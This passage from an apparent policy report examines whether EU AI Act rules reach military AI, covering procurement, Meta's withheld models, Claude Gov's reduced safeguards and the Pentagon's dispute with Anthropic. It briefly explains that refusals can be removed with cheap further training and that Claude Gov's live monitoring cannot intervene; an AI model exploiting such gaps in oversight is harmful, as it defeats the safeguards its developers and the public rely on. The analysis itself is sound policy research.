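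One reason is that origin and security are easier to check. An auditor can add up the cost of components or ask who has access to a server. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed test, and a supplier that isn't sure what would satisfy one ministry is unlikely to redesign its product for all of them. Origin rules also have the support of domestic industry, which gains from strict enforcement.

An AI purchasing condition is most likely to spread through ordinary American arms sales. Foreign armies often buy much the same design as the US military, because a special version costs more and takes longer to support. If a drone's software had to stop at the edge of a set area to pass the Pentagon's tests, the drone might keep that limit when the United States sold it to Poland or Japan. The limit would then have spread through a purchasing condition, without European market access playing a part.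 But the American government sometimes removes or weakens features before export, and the foreign buyer may also ask for changes.

All of this could already be happening without public evidence, because weapons contracts are often secret and ministries are least likely to publish the technical annexes, where a demand for a confirmation step would appear. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that AI conditions don't spread. Sales material may be more revealing than contracts. British companies advertised propulsion equipment as ITAR-free because foreign customers valued it, and a company whose AI had passed a demanding American or European review would have the same reason to mention it when selling to other armies.

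## Company conduct: AI models sold to civilian and military buyers

A company that sells the same AI model to hospitals and armies could spread the EU AI Act's rules to military use even if no army asks for them. Companies publish far more about their civilian business than about their military contracts, so the civilian evidence is the better place to start. If the Act doesn't change what companies sell to civilians outside Europe, it probably won't change what they sell to armies either.

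### What companies disclose about the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company, analysed more than 100,000 pieces of data on 2,973 companies worldwide. The data come from the AI Company Data Initiative, the project behind the foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. American companies are the largest group among these, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The foundation describes the Brussels Effect as "not yet broad-based" and strongest where companies have most to gain from following the Act.

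The 47% is a share of the companies that cite the Act, not of all companies outside the EU. In an invented example, 2,550 of 3,000 companies are based outside the EU, and 300 of the 3,000 cite the Act. If 47% of those 300 are non-EU companies, that is 141 companies, or about 6% of the non-EU companies in the sample. The other 159 are about 35% of the EU companies. In that case the Act would matter mostly in Europe, even though nearly half the companies citing it were based outside the EU.

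A company can also cite the Act without following it. An American company that uses AI to screen job applicants in Paris has to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties there, but a mention of the Act in its annual report doesn't show whether it gives applicants in Cleveland the same protections.

### Products that came late to Europe

Some companies have limited the reach of European rules by launching their AI products later in Europe, or not at all. MLex reports that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that the GDPR was the main regulatory barrier in the period they studied. The AI Act was rarely the main reason for delaying or withholding a product.

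In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Americans kept using the assistant. Meta launched it in the EU in March 2025, at first only as a text chatbot.

Meta also withheld a model. In September 2024 it released versions of Llama that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Two months later it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, including these versions, although its policy otherwise banned military uses.

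Meta could give up European users of one model and gain military users for it elsewhere, without changing the model for either group. This is evidence against the spread of EU rules. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for its decision to give up the European users, but it was campaigning against that regulation at the time, so its explanation may be partly political.

### Which duties change the model

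Most large developers sell in the EU and have duties under the AI Act for their general-purpose models. These duties are heavier for models with systemic risk, as Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. Companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The four companies that signed large AI contracts with the Pentagon that month (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) all accepted the code's chapter on safety and security. xAI accepted only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

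If an army uses the same model as European civilians, some of these duties could affect what it gets, while others produce only documents.

| Duty | Which models | What it changes | Effect on an army that uses the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | Systemic risk | Training, filters or access | Depends on how the company reduces the risk |
| Protect the weights from theft | Systemic risk | The company's own security | Enemies are less likely to steal the model from the company |
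| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk | The company's procedures | None, unless the company then fixes the model |
| Respect copyright holders who opt out | All | Training data | A slightly different model |
| Keep technical documentation | All | Documents | None, unless the army asks for it |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | A public document | The army can read it, as anyone can |

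Testing alone changes nothing. If a developer finds that its new model could help attackers break into the control software of power stations, it could retrain the model without the relevant material, train the finished model to refuse such requests, or block them with a filter on its website.

An army that runs the model on its own network doesn't get the website's filter. It may not get the refusals either, because a developer can make a less restrictive version with some further training, which costs far less than building a new model. Material left out of training would almost certainly be missing from the army's version too, because restoring it would require the early and expensive forking that Siegmann and Anderljung describe.

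The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that companies must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Some military units carry out cyberattacks and manipulation as part of their job. The code does not require a human to approve a strike. So the EU's rules for models restrain some abilities that armies would pay to have, but barely address the military uses that worry people most.

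The testing is also hard to credit to the EU. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 committing it to test its models for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI published a similar one that December, both before the Act became law. The code's drafters borrowed a good deal from such policies. If an army in Australia buys a carefully tested American model, the testing may have been the initiative of the company, which also influenced the European rule.

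### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes, take the model off the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By late November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use its stronger powers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare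 about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

AI developers comply unevenly with one of the EU AI Act's cheapest duties, which is to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* explains that the summary should let copyright holders and privacy regulators see what went into a model. On the day enforcement began, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. If companies neglect a duty required for sales in the EU, they are unlikely to take on more expensive ones for customers elsewhere.

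Researchers will get their first good test if the Commission orders a developer to change how a model behaves. They could then compare the versions the developer sells in Europe, in the United States and to armies.

### Cheverton's case for indirect effects

Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, argues that military exclusions won't keep civilian rules from affecting defence. Her report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares AI rules in the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and Singapore, along with international initiatives. Little in them applies directly to armies, but she thinks the boundaries of the exclusions are "porous" because the same technology serves civilian and military customers.

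Rules on general-purpose models are her clearest example. If a regulator restricts a model that many products depend on, a defence product built on it may become less capable, even though the law exempts that product. She also expects limits on police AI to make some military tools more expensive, because fewer customers would share the cost of developing them. A public register of civilian models could help an enemy work out which model a military system was built on. Courts could also affect armies by how they interpret civilian liability laws for work outside military operations.

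Cheverton mostly treats these effects as risks, but she wants defence officials to welcome some civilian rules and recommends that military technical standards follow civilian ones as far as possible. If ministries took this advice, European testing methods could reach armies, though they would do so through purchasing conditions.

PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored the paper. The Atlantic Council states that donors do not determine its conclusions. Still, a defence supplier has an interest in the paper's emphasis on costs and its advice that the industry should take part in debates on civilian regulation. The argument about shared models doesn't depend on who paid for it, and Almada and Radu independently reached a similar conclusion. The argument's main weakness is that it concerns what could happen. A model that a company has sold to both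 civilian and military buyers can help show whether civilian safeguards still apply after a sale to an army.

### Claude and Claude Gov

Anthropic sells its Claude models to the public and has offered a separate series, Claude Gov, to American national security agencies. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. A later lawsuit revealed how the versions differ. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of these details.

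| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions | Refuses less often when handling classified material, according to Anthropic |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | The full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence |

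In 2025 a civilian agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was using the stricter commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The theory predicts this difference between a standard product and a separate build.

The live monitoring also fits the theory. Anthropic could remove the power to intervene without training a new model, and it did so for customers who didn't want a supplier interrupting their work. The refusals fit less well, because they come from training and should be harder to change, yet Anthropic changed them too. Only what a developer settles early, such as the bulk of the training data, may be hard enough to change that it reliably reaches armies.

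A correction that Anthropic made to commercial Claude would not reach the Pentagon automatically. A router manufacturer can send an army a security fix as a small update, but a deployed model stays as it is until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it.

Anthropic chose these safeguards itself, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov five months before the Act's duties for models began, so none of the safeguards is evidence of European influence. They do show how easily a developer can make a military version of a model with fewer safeguards.

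### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic kept two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these as a problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a contract worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using AI in everyday work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance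 that existing American law was not written to address.

The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide, within the law, how its military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company during an operation to ask for an exception. A military has good reason to reject that arrangement. Anthropic publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

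On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He said the department would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop its own partners from working with the company. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger.

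Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March, with an order to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days. Negotiations continued on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

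### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had denied the company a fair process, and had no legal basis for banning every defence contractor from dealing with it. One of the dangers the Pentagon had cited was that Anthropic could change or shut down a model after delivery, but she found that the company had no means of doing so.

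The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's Claude, citing an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

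On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and they do not oblige the court to rehear this one.

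Anthropic could win the rehearing and still lose the Pentagon as a customer. Lin noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier. A court can protect a company from punishment for refusing a contract term, but it can't force a military to buy a model with restrictions the military doesn't want.

### How the Pentagon replaced a supplier

Michael told reporters that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. The military now uses models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an obvious reason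 to describe the change as a success.

The move took more than six months, so replacing a model inside a classified system is not quite as easy as swapping the plug-in that Crum describes, but the Pentagon did it. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute, and that the department now wants several. Each additional supplier makes it easier for the department to refuse a company's terms.

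The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports indicating that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A supplier may still have some influence over its terms, at least while no rival can match its product.

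### What a large buyer can do

The Pentagon could threaten much more of Anthropic's business than one contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Most of that threat came from the Pentagon's attempt to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. An ordinary customer could not do this, and Lin found it illegal. A company deciding whether to resist in future can't be sure that a court will intervene in time.

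Even so, Anthropic did not change its terms. The Pentagon got the result it wanted by buying from companies that would accept "all lawful uses". A safeguard in one supplier's contract applies only while the military uses that supplier, so Anthropic's two restrictions disappeared from most of the Pentagon's classified work.

Anthropic set the disputed restrictions itself, and the AI Act would not require either of them for purely military or security uses. The dispute therefore doesn't test whether EU rules spread, but it shows how strongly one very large military customer objects to limits on use, which would matter if the EU ever tried to require such limits.

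A safeguard required by the EU would, in one respect, be harder for a company to bargain away than one it had chosen itself. Anthropic could have quickly deleted its own restrictions and kept selling Claude everywhere. If the EU had required a feature of the model itself, Anthropic could have removed it for the Pentagon only by leaving the European market or making another version of the model, though it already had another version.

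Constantin (2026) argues in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European company in Anthropic's position would have only its contract to rely on, because the AI Act excludes defence, and adds in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe. This is right about the Act, but the contrast with the United States is smaller than it suggests, because Anthropic also had only its contract. It won in California because of constitutional protections against retaliation and unfair procedure, not because American law supports limits on military AI.

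### What stays classified

Outsiders know an unusual amount about Claude Gov because Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's contracts with the other developers are harder to study. The news website The Intercept had to go to court to get more than 400 pages of documents about the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes many of the documents as heavily redacted. They include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

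The documents show that developers agreed to build prototypes for uses that include warfighting and intelligence, with data passing both ways between them and the military. The companies' announcements revealed much less. Google described its contract in terms of efficiency and "agile, proven technology".

It is hard to say what replaced Anthropic's restrictions. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement and described the safeguards in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was judging a competitor in the middle of the dispute, so his opinion doesn't settle the matter, but the public can't check OpenAI's description either.

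A developer may know little more than the public about how an army uses its model. Anthropic could not see the risk scores or the military's prompts to Claude, and it had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. If an officer had broken them on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it.
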